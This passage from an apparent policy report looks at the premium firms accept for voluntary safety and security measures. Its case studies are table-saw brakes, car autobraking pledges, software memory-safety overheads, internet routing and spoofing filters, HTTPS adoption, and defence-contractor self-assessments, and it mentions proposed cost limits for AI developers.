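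Judging by the agency's figures, manufacturers probably expected to pay for very few injuries. The agency put the cost of injuries over the life of an average bench saw at $3,503, including medical bills, lost work and suffering. It assumed that the brake would prevent 90% of this. If manufacturers had to pay a tenth of the cost of injuries, the brake would save them about $315 per saw, more than the low estimate of its cost. In practice, most of the cost of injuries falls on the injured users and their insurers and employers.

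Proposals to add a blade-stopping requirement to the voluntary standard for table saws failed in UL votes in 2015 and 2016. The CPSC proposed a federal rule in 2017 and a revised version in 2023. Manufacturers consistently fought it, arguing that it would raise prices, LAist reported. The Federal Trade Commission also recommended dropping it, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*.

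In August 2025 the CPSC's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, announced that the agency would withdraw the proposal. In a statement quoted in Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning Point”*, he criticised regulations that "impose unnecessary costs, restrict consumer choice, or reduce competition". The agency formally withdrew the proposal on September 29, more than 22 years after the petition (CPSC, 2025), so manufacturers that had refused to pay for the brake were never required to.

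### From Ford's 1956 safety package to automatic braking

In 1956, Ford tried to sell safety features that no law required. Its "Lifeguard" cars came with stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to reduce injury to the driver's chest in a crash. Padding for the dashboard and sun visors cost $18 extra, according to *1956 Ford & Meteor Brochures Facts Stats Archives*, which also lists a seat belt at $5. The Henry Ford's *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design* gives $9 for seat belts. The padding and a belt added just over 1% to the price of a car that cost about $2,000.

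Ford neither gained nor lost sales against its main rival, Chevrolet, in 1956 and the following years, and it kept its safety features for longer than a year, according to Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*. Safety does not seem to have driven buyers away, but it brought Ford no visible reward either. Even this is uncertain, because styling and other changes also affected sales. Many people in the industry drew the stronger conclusion that "safety doesn't sell", according to The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*. Ford's safety advertising faded after a few months, and Curbside Classic's *Vintage Brochure* lists several possible reasons, including pressure from General Motors and the arrival of more exciting products to promote.

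Sixty years later, in March 2016, 20 carmakers that together held more than 99% of the US market promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on virtually all new cars by September 2022 (IIHS, 2016). The system detects an imminent collision and brakes if the driver doesn't. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, announced the pledge jointly with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes federal safety rules for cars. The law that makes the CPSC rely on voluntary standards does not apply to NHTSA, but carmakers knew the agency could require the technology.

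All 20 companies eventually kept the promise, which IIHS counted as fulfilled when more than 95% of a company's vehicles had the system. Ten had kept it by 2020, when five others still fitted the system to less than half of their vehicles (IIHS, *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule*, 2020). Stellantis went from 43% to more than 95% in a single year (Autobody News, *3 More Automakers Fulfill Pledge to Make Autobrake Nearly Universal*). The last five, General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati, Porsche and Kia, kept it in the final year, which ended in August 2023 (IIHS, *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles*, 2023).

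Cost as a share of the car's price does not explain this order. Audi, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Tesla finished first, and Porsche, Maserati and Jaguar Land Rover were among the last, though all seven sell expensive cars. The rush at the end suggests that the deadline and the yearly publication of results influenced at least the slower companies.

The pledge required much less than the technology can do. A car passed if it slowed by at least 10 mph in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both, according to Automotive Fleet's *Automakers Fulfill Autobrake Pledge for Light-Duty Vehicles*. In 2024 NHTSA issued a far stricter rule that will require cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, according to AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*.

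NHTSA estimated that its automatic emergency braking rule would add about $23 to the cost of a new vehicle, which is less than 0.1% of the price of a $30,000 car. The estimate covers only improvements to systems that nearly all new cars already have, so it excludes what carmakers spent to fulfil the original pledge. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) made some of the changes that carmakers and others had requested but kept the main compliance date of September 1, 2029. NHTSA (2025) then delayed the amendments' effective date until March 20, 2025.

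### Was it the cost or the threat?

| Measure | Extra cost per unit | Price of the product | Share of price | Who adopted it voluntarily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic automatic braking | Unknown (the stricter federal rule adds about $23) | $30,000, for example | Unknown (under 0.1% for the stricter rule) | All 20 carmakers |
| Generator shutoff (G300) | Probably less than $53 | $1,000 on average | Probably under 5% | 30% of the market, or 68% of PGMA members' shipments |
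| Generator shutoff and low emissions | $53 | $1,000 on average | About 5% | 5% of the market |
| Blade-stopping bench saw | $193–651 | $129–1,499 | 13% to about 500% | SawStop, and Bosch until the import ban |

Compliance was highest for cars, partial for generators and almost absent for saws. If basic automatic braking cost a small share of a car's price, compliance was lower where the premium was higher. A strict limit on the premium firms will accept could produce this pattern, but three products are little evidence for one, and saw makers also faced a patent holder who was prepared to sue.

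The timing of the generator standards is better evidence that the threat of regulation mattered. Hundreds of people died between 2006, when the CPSC first raised the possibility of a rule, and 2016, but the manufacturers' association began writing its carbon monoxide requirements only around the time the agency proposed specific limits. The cost of a sensor is unlikely to have fallen enough in those few months to explain the change.

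Most table saw manufacturers did not adopt the brake, even after two formal proposals. They may have doubted that the agency would finish the rule, or the brake may have been too expensive for the cheap saws that most customers bought. The record cannot separate these explanations, because the brake was the most expensive measure and the agency also never carried out its threat to regulate.

The threat of regulation seems to have determined whether an industry acted, and cost seems to have influenced how much it offered. Carmakers and generator makers both adopted something weaker than the rule their regulator later wrote or proposed, and saw makers settled for guards. Few generator makers paid for low emissions, although the cost would have been about 5% of the product's price, which is within some of the limits proposed for AI developers. They could present a cheaper standard to the CPSC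 as adequate, so the stricter one offered little additional protection from regulation.

A voluntary standard can be worth its cost even if it only delays a law. The CPSC estimated that its generator rule would raise manufacturing costs by an average of $127 million a year, so each year without the rule saves manufacturers and their customers roughly that amount. The stricter braking rule will start applying to most carmakers 13 years after their pledge.

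## How much slowdown software makers accept for security

Unlike a table saw with a brake, a program with extra security checks usually sells for the same price, but it runs more slowly or needs more memory. Engineers call this extra running time, memory or computing "overhead". More than a decade ago, security researchers published percentage limits on overhead, much like the 10% that Leike suggested for AI models. Software makers' later decisions tested those limits.

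### What a memory error is

A program keeps its data in memory, which works like a long row of numbered boxes. Say a list of ten names fills boxes 101 to 110, and the program tries to access an eleventh. It should stop with an error, but in C and C++, the languages of most browsers and operating systems, it may instead read or overwrite whatever is in box 111. An attacker who can choose which position the program accesses may be able to read a password, or take control of the program by changing which instructions it runs next. In a related error, called use-after-free, a program gives up a box but keeps using it after something else has been stored there. *Safety at Scale* (Yasuda, 2025) cites a Google estimate that memory errors account for 75% of the catalogued flaws that attackers exploited before a fix existed.

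The obvious remedy is to compare the requested position with the length of the list before every access. Each comparison takes almost no time, but a busy program accesses memory billions of times, so the delays add up. Checking takes longer when the program uses a pointer, a bare memory address with no length attached, because the defence has to record where each pointer's data begin and end, keep that record up to date and look it up before each use.

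Languages such as Java, Python and Rust have these checks built in. But companies have billions of lines of C and C++ that they cannot realistically rewrite, so researchers look for ways to add protection to existing programs automatically.

### Where the 5% and 10% limits come from

In *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (2013), Szekeres, Payer and colleagues compared published defences against memory errors and noted which were in common use. They concluded that defences with an overhead above roughly 10% tend not to be widely adopted. They added that some people put the limit at 5%, and cited the rules of a Microsoft prize contest for new defences.

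| Defence | Average slowdown | Worst slowdown | In common use in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the processor from running data as instructions | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Loading shared libraries at random addresses | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Stack cookies, secret values that reveal some overwriting | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Shadow stack, a second copy of the addresses a program returns to | 5% | 12% | No |
| Loading the whole program at a random address (32-bit computers) | 10% | 26% | No |
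| Write integrity testing, which limits where each instruction can write | 10% | 25% | No |
| Control-flow integrity, which limits where the program can jump | 16% | 45% | No |
| Full bounds checking of pointers | 67% | 150% | No |
| Full bounds checking and use-after-free checks | 116% | 300% | No |

A limit of 1% would fit the figures in the table better than a limit of 10%, because every defence in common use had an average overhead of about zero and the lowest overhead among unused defences was 5%. Szekeres and colleagues wrote that "only solutions with negligible overhead are adopted in practice". They inferred this from which defences were in use and did not study how any company made its decision. They took the overheads from the developers of each defence, who had tested different programs on different machines, and called the numbers "rough estimates".

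Write integrity testing also raises false alarms when a protected program uses an unprotected library, and a false alarm can stop a program that is working correctly. The researchers blamed such compatibility problems, rather than the slowdown, for the failure of write integrity testing and control-flow integrity to spread. In a magazine article a year later, Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2014) wrote that compatibility problems kept the same two kinds of defence out of use "despite their acceptable overhead", which they put at 10–45%. They thought overhead was likely to be a barrier only if it doubled the running time, though they admitted that this judgement was subjective. The researchers who proposed the 10% limit were therefore flexible about it.

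A published limit on slowdown can also distort the measurements compared with it. In *SoK: Benchmarking Flaws in Systems Security*, van der Kouwe, Heiser and colleagues call such limits "fairly arbitrary" and describe researchers under pressure to get their defences below them. They examined 50 papers on defences from leading conferences and found an average of five measurement flaws per paper. Only one paper had no flaws, though they found no evidence of deliberate cheating.

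One of these flaws can hide almost any overhead. Suppose a server uses 10% of its processor's capacity, and a new defence doubles the computing each request needs. The server now uses 20% and still answers every request on time, so a researcher who measures only the number of requests answered will report no overhead. A company that tries a defence with a published overhead of 4% may therefore find that the real overhead is far higher. If the company then rejects the defence, it will wrongly appear from the public record that 4% was too much.

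### Random addresses on old and new processors

Loading the whole program at a random address was the best example of a defence that people left off because of its overhead. Attackers often reuse instructions already in a program, which requires knowing where they are in memory. If the program loads at a different address each time, attackers have to guess the address or find another flaw that reveals it.

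A program that can run from any memory address is safer, but it has to be built in a slightly different form. On 32-bit PC processors, this form occupies one of the few registers, which hold the values the processor is working on, so the processor has to fetch values from memory more often. *Too much PIE is bad for performance* (Payer, 2012) compared 19 standard test programs built both ways and found an average slowdown of 10%. Individual slowdowns ranged from under 1% to 26%, the highest being for a chess program. At the time, Ubuntu, a popular version of the Linux operating system, built only 27 programs in the safer form.

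The newer 64-bit processors have twice as many registers and can locate data relative to the current instruction, so they do not need to set a register aside. In a quick test, Payer measured an average slowdown of 3.6% on them. According to Ubuntu's *Default compiler and linker flags*, Ubuntu made the safer form standard on 64-bit computers in version 16.10, released in October 2016, more than four years after Payer's report. This delay suggests that a slowdown below 5% was not enough to bring about prompt adoption.

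A year later, Ubuntu extended the default to every type of processor. The slowdown on processors with few registers had not fallen below the 5% limit, and Ubuntu still describes it as 5–10%, but its developers now judged the security benefits "significant enough" to accept it.

They may have found this easier because fewer people were using 32-bit computers. In a 2015 discussion among developers of Fedora, another version of Linux, Miloslav Trmač was convinced that 64-bit programs should use random addresses by default. He was torn about 32-bit machines, where he remembered an overhead of about 10%. He wavered between "this is too much overhead" and thinking those machines no longer mattered enough to justify a separate setting (quoted in Jelinek, 2015, *F22 System Wide Change*). If one user in twenty still had a 32-bit computer (an invented share), a 10% slowdown on those machines would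 average 0.5% across all users.

Fedora had previously required such protections only for a short list of packages and left the decision on the rest to the volunteers and employees who prepared them. Red Hat, which sponsors Fedora, wrote that most of the arguments were about whether the security benefit outweighed the overhead. Setting a default decides that question for everyone. An Ubuntu user who wanted the lost speed back would have to rebuild the programs, which very few people would do, so the default's survival shows that Ubuntu's developers accepted the slowdown but is little evidence of what users would have chosen.

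Building programs to load at random addresses also makes their files larger. *Reducing code size of Position Independent Executables (PIE)* (2017), a message on the binutils mailing list, reported an increase of more than 5% and proposed ways to reduce it. By then Ubuntu had made this safer method its default on 64-bit computers.

### Chrome's response to Spectre and Meltdown

Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting the work early. If the guess is wrong, they discard the result, but the work leaves traces. In 2018 software makers had to respond to Spectre and Meltdown, newly discovered attacks that use these traces to read data that should be inaccessible. A malicious website could steal information from another site open in the same browser, even if the browser had no bugs.

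Browser makers first made their clocks less precise, because the attacks depend on timing, and changed how browsers translate websites' code into processor instructions. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) reports that some of the translation changes slowed certain tasks by up to 15%. New variants kept appearing, and it was hard to block them all this way.

Google's Chrome team was already developing a more thorough defence called site isolation, which puts each website into a separate process. The operating system keeps processes apart, so a site that reads everything in its own process finds no other site's data. The team had begun the work to protect against ordinary browser bugs, and Spectre made it urgent. Google's *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (July 2018) announced that the feature was on by default for desktop users. Earlier versions had offered it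 to companies as an experimental option while engineers were still fixing known problems.

In October 2018 the team compared equal groups of Windows users with and without site isolation. Total memory use rose by 9–13%, from 610 to 685 megabytes for the median user. The time before a page first showed any content rose by at most 2.25%, partly because Chrome kept a spare process ready. Going back or forward to a recently visited page slowed more, because Chrome spent little time waiting for the network and so had less chance to start a process during the wait. At the fast end of the range, it took 227 milliseconds instead of 177, an increase of 28%.

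Reis and colleagues write that the team was "willing to accept" the extra memory use because the attacks were severe and the alternatives poor. This fits Szekeres and colleagues' opinion that memory overhead matters much less than running time for most programs. A 10% limit on every kind of overhead would have made site isolation borderline at best.

Chrome uses site isolation more sparingly on phones, which often have less memory. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation*, the Android version isolates only some sites, originally those that users log into, and only on devices with at least 2 gigabytes of memory. The overhead is about 3–5%, compared with 10–13% in the first desktop version. Users can choose to isolate every site on their phones for more protection. Those who have trouble with site isolation can turn it off through a hidden settings page, where the option is labeled "not recommended".

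Once site isolation was on, the Chrome team removed its earlier changes that had slowed websites' code and restored the precise clocks that some web applications needed. The removal of a fix that slowed code by up to 15% is only weak evidence of a 10% limit on slowdown, because the team had shipped that fix during an emergency and removed it after finding something that protected users better. Operating systems and processors still need their own fixes to stop attacks that reach from one process into another.

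### How bounds checks became cheap

For decades, bounds checking looked far too slow to be practical. A method from 1997 slowed programs by a factor of 11 to 12. Szekeres and colleagues report that later methods reduced the overhead to about 120% in 2006 and 60% in 2009, though the tests differed and the methods gave slightly different protection.

Yasuda recalls that when Google's engineers began trying bounds checks in late 2022, they still believed the checks would slow live services too much. They used a hardened version of a standard C++ library, which supplies programmers with lists and other data structures and checks positions within them. The engineers turned on the checks first in tests, then in trial systems and a few live services. By 2024 the checks were on by default across the company's servers, including those for Search, Gmail and YouTube. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety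 to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) gives the average overhead as 0.30%.

Several groups had helped keep the slowdown small. Newer programming languages require bounds checks, so compiler developers had improved compilers, the tools that turn source code into a program, to remove checks that can never fail. For example, a loop that stops at the end of a list doesn't need to check its position at every step. Apple's engineers had built an efficient version of the checks, and *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025) describes Apple and Google's collaboration on it. Google also arranged each program's code based on which parts run most often, and removed an unnecessary check that had kept the overhead at 0.35%.

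The 67% and 0.3% slowdowns are for different levels of protection. The 67% slowdown came from checking every pointer, while Google's checks cover only the library's own data structures, in code that contains roughly ten million pointer declarations. Google also left the checks out of a very small number of components and a few sections of code where speed was critical. The checks still exposed more than 1,000 bugs, and Google expects them to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 each year. Crashes from invalid memory access fell by 30%.

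Even a 0.3% overhead is expensive for a company of Google's size. If it had, say, a million servers, it would need about 3,000 more to do the same work. Google writes that the change took "a substantial commitment of computing resources". Fewer crashes and easier debugging presumably saved some money, so the net premium was smaller than 0.3% of its computing and could even have been negative.

Yasuda says that checking for use-after-free errors while a program runs slows it much less than it used to, but still several times as much as bounds checks do. Google's engineers focused on analysing the code before it runs, which adds no slowdown but catches fewer errors. It would have prevented about 17% of the use-after-free errors that the company detected in its live services. If the run-time checks slowed programs five times as much as the 0.3% for bounds checks, the slowdown would be only 1.5%.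 A slowdown well below the 5% limit may therefore have deterred Google, unless the checks were also difficult to fit to its existing code.

The C++ library that Google uses lets other programmers choose among several levels of checking, including none. LLVM's *Hardening Modes*, the library's documentation, recommends the fast level for most projects. C++26, the latest version of the language, standardises such checks, which the three main C++ libraries already offered in incompatible forms. Dargo (2026), in *C++26*, calls Google's experience the strongest argument for the change. By publishing its 0.30% figure, Google helped to persuade people who could not have run a trial on that scale.

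Apple went further in 2025 by building memory protection into its chips. With memory tagging, each piece of memory has a small label, and pointers that may use it carry the same label. If the labels differ, the access fails. Changing the label when memory is reused lets the processor catch many use-after-free errors as well as out-of-bounds accesses. Apple describes the protection as always on for devices with A19 and M5 chips or later.

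In 2013 Szekeres and colleagues noted that protection built into hardware has negligible overhead, but they set the idea aside because they considered adding new features to processors unrealistic. Apple could add them because it designs both the chips and the software that runs on them. Much of the cost shifts to designing and making the chip, which slowdown figures do not include. People with older devices cannot get this protection, even if they would accept a slower phone.

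### Fixed limit, weak demand or waiting

| Measure | Running time | Memory or size | What the maker did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random addresses, 64-bit (Ubuntu) | 3.6% slower on average | Program files over 5% larger | Default from 2016 |
| Random addresses, 32-bit (Ubuntu) | 5–10% slower | Not measured separately | Default from 2017 |
| Site isolation, desktop (Chrome) | Pages at most 2.25% slower to appear | 9–13% more memory | Default from 2018 |
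| Changes to code translation (Chrome) | Up to 15% slower on some tasks | Unknown | Removed after site isolation |
| Library bounds checks (Google's servers) | 0.3% | Unknown | Default by 2024 |

None of the lasting defaults in the table slows programs by more than 10% on average, so the 10% limit has roughly held up for running time. The 5% limit has not, because Ubuntu knowingly exceeded it. Staying below a limit was not enough for adoption, as the four-year wait on 64-bit computers shows. Chrome's developers applied different standards to memory and speed, and to desktops and phones, so a software maker seems to have several limits, depending on which resource its users are short of.

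Weak demand for security could produce the same pattern. Users notice a slow program immediately but usually cannot tell whether it is safe, so a maker gains little from protection that slows its software. If so, the 10% threshold is the point at which the benefits makers expected in 2013 no longer justified the slowdown, and it should move when those benefits change. Chrome's response to Spectre fits this explanation well, since the team accepted a large increase in memory use while a serious threat was in the news. So does Ubuntu's decision to accept the old 32-bit penalty for a benefit it had come to value more. But site isolation was also becoming technically ready in 2018, and 32-bit computers were disappearing, so neither case shows the effect of demand alone.

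Google's adoption of bounds checks looks more like a case of waiting until the slowdown was small. Attackers had exploited out-of-bounds errors for decades, so no new threat explains the timing. The slowdown had shrunk, but the engineers learned how small it was only when they measured it. Until then, they were rejecting the checks based on a partly outdated estimate. A company can therefore refuse a measure that slows its software by 0.3% because it believes the slowdown is much larger, and an outsider would easily mistake this for a very strict limit.

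Waiting also lets a company benefit from other companies' engineering without contributing. Google benefited from compiler improvements made for other languages and from Apple's work on the library, and smaller companies can now benefit from Google's work. If everyone had waited, the checks would have stayed slow. Like the two large merged firms in the earlier example, Apple and Google each run so much software that they could gain from improving the checks even if other companies used the improvements for free.

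The overheads in the table also fell on different people. Chrome's users supplied the extra memory, and Ubuntu's users the extra running time, on computers they had already bought. Google and Ubuntu risked losing some of these users to competitors, but did not have to buy 10% more hardware. Google did have to pay for the extra computing on its own servers, where it accepted an overhead of 0.3%.

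## Internet security measures that mainly protect others

Bounds checks on Google's servers protect Google itself, so the company had a reason to measure their cost, which turned out to be low. Other internet security measures also cost little, but they mostly benefit people outside the firm that pays for them. If a low cost were enough to persuade firms to adopt a security measure, they would have adopted these too.

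### Forged sender addresses

Every packet of data on the internet carries its sender's numeric address, but the sending computer fills in that address and can use someone else's. An attacker can knock a website offline by sending small requests to thousands of servers with the website's address as the sender. The servers send their much larger replies to the website and clog its connection.

The victim of an attack that uses forged source addresses can do little about it, but the network where the forged packets start can stop them. An internet provider knows which addresses its customers use, so its routers can discard outgoing packets that carry any other source address. Engineers have recommended this check, called source address validation, since 2000.

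*SAVing the Internet* (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020) lists the costs of source address validation as engineers' time to set up the filters and keep them current, and sometimes better hardware. It doesn't put a price on these and uses network complexity as a proxy. A mistake can also cut off paying customers. *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues) nevertheless describes the costs as "low and falling".

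A network that pays for filtering can still be attacked from every network that doesn't filter. In the ten-firm example, each adopter received a tenth of the benefit it created. The internet has more than 60,000 networks, so if they were all the same size, one that spent $10,000 on filtering (an invented figure) would have to prevent $600 million of damage worldwide to get its money back. It would probably prevent far less, because attackers can move to another network. Filtering also doesn't improve a network's reputation, because customers can't see whether their provider does it.

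### How many networks filter

The longest record comes from Spoofer, a project run by CAIDA, an internet research centre in San Diego. Volunteers install a program that tries to send forged packets from whatever network their computer is on, and CAIDA's servers record which packets arrive. In the year to August 2019, at least a quarter of the tested networks let forged packets out, and Luckie and colleagues found no measurable increase in filtering over the previous decade.

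Little seems to have changed since. In CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing*, a running count of the past year's tests, 579 of 2,686 networks (22%) let forged packets out of at least some of their address blocks. Excluding tests made from behind routers that rewrite sender addresses raises the share to 26%. The true share may be higher, because people on badly run networks are less likely to have heard of Spoofer.

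Roughly three-quarters of the tested networks filter, although they gain almost nothing from it. Lone and colleagues found more filtering at providers that took other security precautions, which suggests that some engineers filter as a matter of professional standards.

Large internet providers have a worse record. Lone and colleagues combined Spoofer's data with a second test and found at least some unfiltered addresses at 250 of 334 major providers in 61 countries. That is a strict standard, since a provider that filters 99% of its addresses still fails. Neither a provider's revenue nor the price of its subscriptions had a significant effect on how much it filtered. If providers left out filters because they couldn't afford them, the richer ones should have filtered more.

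### Notices and public lists

Between 2016 and 2018, the Spoofer team sent 1,877 private emails to networks that had failed the test. Fixes did not become more frequent after each batch. In April 2018 the team began posting monthly lists of failing networks to network operators' mailing lists, and apparent fixes rose from 10.6 to 21.5 a month. The public lists seemed to work as a sanction, but the team had no control group.

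In *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators*, Lone, Frik and colleagues (2022) identified 2,320 operators whose networks let forged packets out and randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of several kinds of notice. Some notices went privately to the operator, some through a national computer security team and some to a public mailing list. Some versions also mentioned what other operators were doing or appealed to the operator's sense of reciprocity.

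| Message | Operators | Apparent fixes after nearly five months |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 345 | 32% |
| Plain notice | 637 | 32% |
| Notice with an appeal to reciprocity | 539 | 32% |
| Notice with a comparison to other operators | 472 | 32% |

Some of these fixes were probably faulty devices going offline, but that would have happened equally in every group. Public listing did better than silence in Brazil, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and the researchers thought it could easily be chance given how many comparisons they had made. The doubling that followed the Spoofer team's public lists may therefore have had another cause.

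In a follow-up survey, 30% of operators said they lacked the technical knowledge to filter, 30% said they lacked the time, and 18% feared outages or slower service. Only 32 operators replied, so these shares are rough. The price of equipment was not among the main reasons, but engineers' time also costs money.

A firm can ignore public exposure for years, as the American network ACS-INTERNET shows. CAIDA's Spoofer project first caught it sending forged packets in September 2016, and CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025) still named it. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) lists it among that month's apparent fixes, nine and a half years after the first failure.

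The monitoring also has a free-riding problem, since everyone can use the results without paying. Funding for CAIDA's *Spoofer* project has lapsed, and the project depends on donations, according to its FAQ.

### Signed routes and the MANRS pledge

Networks announce to each other which addresses they can deliver traffic to, and they have traditionally accepted these announcements without checking them. A network that announces someone else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, can receive traffic meant for those addresses. A system called RPKI reduces this risk. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks then reject announcements that contradict the record.

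Signing, which mainly protects the signer, has spread much further than rejecting false announcements, which mainly protects other people's addresses. According to LACNIC, the address registry for Latin America, the share of routes with a valid signed record rose from 14% in 2019 to 51% in 2025. (All figures here are for IPv4, the older and still common kind of address.) APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) puts the share at 60.3% in February 2026, when only 26.6% of APNIC's measurement points were on networks that rejected invalid routes. APNIC explains that signing is low-risk and clearly beneficial, but operators delay rejecting invalid routes because they might accidentally drop legitimate traffic.

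The 26.6% figure understates the protection, because a few very large networks carry much of the world's traffic. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that invalid routes rarely spread to more than a third of the internet, since many major networks reject them. A network with millions of customers keeps more of the benefit of its own filtering than a small one does. Large providers did worse at blocking forged addresses, however, perhaps because they have more routers to configure.

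China's signed share rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026, after the national address registry began publishing records for the country's main providers. Because the registry did much of this work for them, the increase is weak evidence of what each provider would have paid for.

MANRS, a voluntary pledge that began in 2014, covers several of these precautions. Internet providers that join must register their routes and check their customers' announcements, but blocking forged addresses is only recommended. Joining is free. MANRS has more than 1,300 participants, according to the Internet Society's *Highlights from the First MANRS Community Meeting of 2026* (2026), but growth has flattened.

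*Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) was the first independent audit. Members had signed records for 58% of their address space, compared with 30% for non-members. Over 83% of members fully met the requirement to check customers' announcements, but many had no announcements to check.

| Size of member network | Members | Passed on customers' routes | Of these, fully compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
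| Small | 451 | 104 | 101 (97%) |
| Medium | 319 | 307 | 200 (65%) |
| Large | 24 | 24 | 0 |

Among the 435 members that had any checking to do, the compliance rate was 69%. Even the large members passed on fewer bad routes than large non-members. But networks that already cared about security were probably more likely to join, so the audit can't show how much the pledge changed their behaviour.

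Luckie and colleagues found a sign that some members of MANRS, a voluntary routing security program, had adopted its measure against forged addresses in name only. MANRS asks applicants to submit a result from Spoofer, which tests whether a network lets out packets with forged source addresses. In tests that members had probably run on themselves, 11% of the networks let forged packets out. In tests more likely to have been run by visitors, 25% did, about the same as for networks in general.

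MANRS doesn't publish which members fall short. In a survey this year, participants asked for stronger auditing rather than stricter rules. The grant that keeps membership free is shrinking, so MANRS (2026) is looking for sponsors, and it tells them that the initiative "has eased regulatory pressure" in the United States and the European Union. If that is true, members benefit, but so do networks that never joined.

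### Why HTTPS spread and DNSSEC didn't

Website owners can help visitors avoid impostors in two ways. DNSSEC adds a signature to the records that translate a domain name into a numeric address, so a computer looking up the name can reject a forged answer. HTTPS encrypts the connection and uses a certificate to prove that the site controls the name in the address bar.

DNSSEC has been available at the top of the domain name system since July 2010 and for .com names since March 2011. Yet Chung and colleagues found in *A Longitudinal, End-to-End View of the DNSSEC Ecosystem* (2017) that only about 1% of .com, .net and .org names used it. Nearly a third of those lacked a record needed to check the signature. Only 12% of the lookup servers that requested signatures then checked them.

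A site owner gains little from signing a domain name with DNSSEC. Visitors see no difference, few of their computers check the signature, and an error can make the site unreachable. HTTPS already stops many of the impostors that signing guards against, because they can't normally get a certificate for a name they don't control. But in the Netherlands and Sweden, the organisations that manage national domain names gave sellers a small yearly discount for each signed name, and by 2017 about half of each country's names were signed. Sellers could sign thousands of names automatically, so a small discount per name was enough to make signing worthwhile.

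The share of pages loaded over HTTPS in Google Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. Three changes made HTTPS more attractive to site owners.

| Change | Date | Effect on the site owner | Share of pages loaded over HTTPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's search ranking | August 2014 | A slight advantage in search results, at no charge | 30–45% in 2015 (Chrome) |
| Free automated certificates from Let's Encrypt | December 2015 | Price falls from roughly $10 to several hundred dollars a year to zero | Under 40% at launch, 58% in June 2017 (Firefox) |
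| Chrome's "Not secure" warnings | January 2017 for pages asking for passwords or card numbers, July 2018 for all unencrypted pages | Visitors see a warning unless the owner switches | 58% in June 2017, 81% in February 2020 (Firefox) |

The search ranking was probably the weakest of these. Google said at the start that it affected fewer than 1% of searches, although some owners may have switched because they expected a larger effect.

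Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation, almost eliminated the premium for site owners by removing the price of certificates and most of the work. The company StartCom had offered free certificates for years, but owners had to install and renew them by hand. Let's Encrypt's software did this automatically. By January 2019, Let's Encrypt accounted for more valid certificates than all its competitors combined. In early 2020 it served about 192 million websites on a yearly budget of $3.35 million, or less than 2 cents per site, and sponsors paid most of it.

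The number of top 100 websites using HTTPS by default rose from 37 in October 2016 to 71 a year later. The price of certificates can't explain this increase, because a few hundred dollars a year was negligible for sites that large. They more likely feared that customers would see Google's warnings about sites without HTTPS, which Google announced in September 2016 and began introducing in January 2017. Small sites had more to gain from free certificates, but they faced the warnings too, so the overall figures can't separate the two effects.

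### Defence contractors who graded themselves

American defence contractors have been required by contract to protect sensitive military information, so their security spending was never purely voluntary. But for years the government mostly relied on contractors to report their own compliance. A contractor that did not fully comply saved money, while much of the harm from stolen designs fell on the armed forces.

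The standard has 110 requirements, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), and contractors were supposed to meet them by the end of 2017. They graded themselves on a scale from −203 to 110. Tevora, a security consultancy, notes that they could report an imperfect score as long as they reported one.

In July 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that contractors did not consistently follow the security rules they had promised to follow. Auditors found weak passwords, systems that didn't require a second proof of identity, and known flaws that hadn't been fixed. The contractor MORSECORP gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142, but it didn't correct the figure until June 2023, after the government had issued a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million to settle the case in 2025. A prosecuted company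 isn't typical, but its case shows how inaccurate a self-assessment could be.

The department's answer was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, which would make most contractors that handle such information hire an outside assessor. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) reports that the department expected 35% of its contractors to need outside certification at this level and only 2% to be allowed to assess themselves. In its 2024 rule, the department estimated the cost over three years:

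| Assessment against the 110 requirements | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| By the company itself | About $37,000 | About $49,000 |
| By an outside assessor | About $105,000 | About $118,000 |

Outside certification would cost 0.7% of revenue for a small company with revenue of $5 million a year, and less than 0.01% for a company with $500 million. These estimates cover only the cost of proving compliance. The department left out the cost of the security measures themselves because contractors had already agreed to pay for them.

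New contracts were due to start requiring outside certification on November 10, 2026. On July 13 the department suspended that step and asked for information about costs to small businesses, according to BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* (2026). *The CMMC November 2026 Deadline Is Suspended* (2026), a security company's running guide, reports that the suspension became binding regulation on September 3. Contractors can again win work with a self-assessment, though a senior official must now formally vouch for it. The security requirements still apply, and BDO says some companies continue to hire outside assessors, presumably because a certificate may help them win contracts.

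### When a cheap measure pays nothing back

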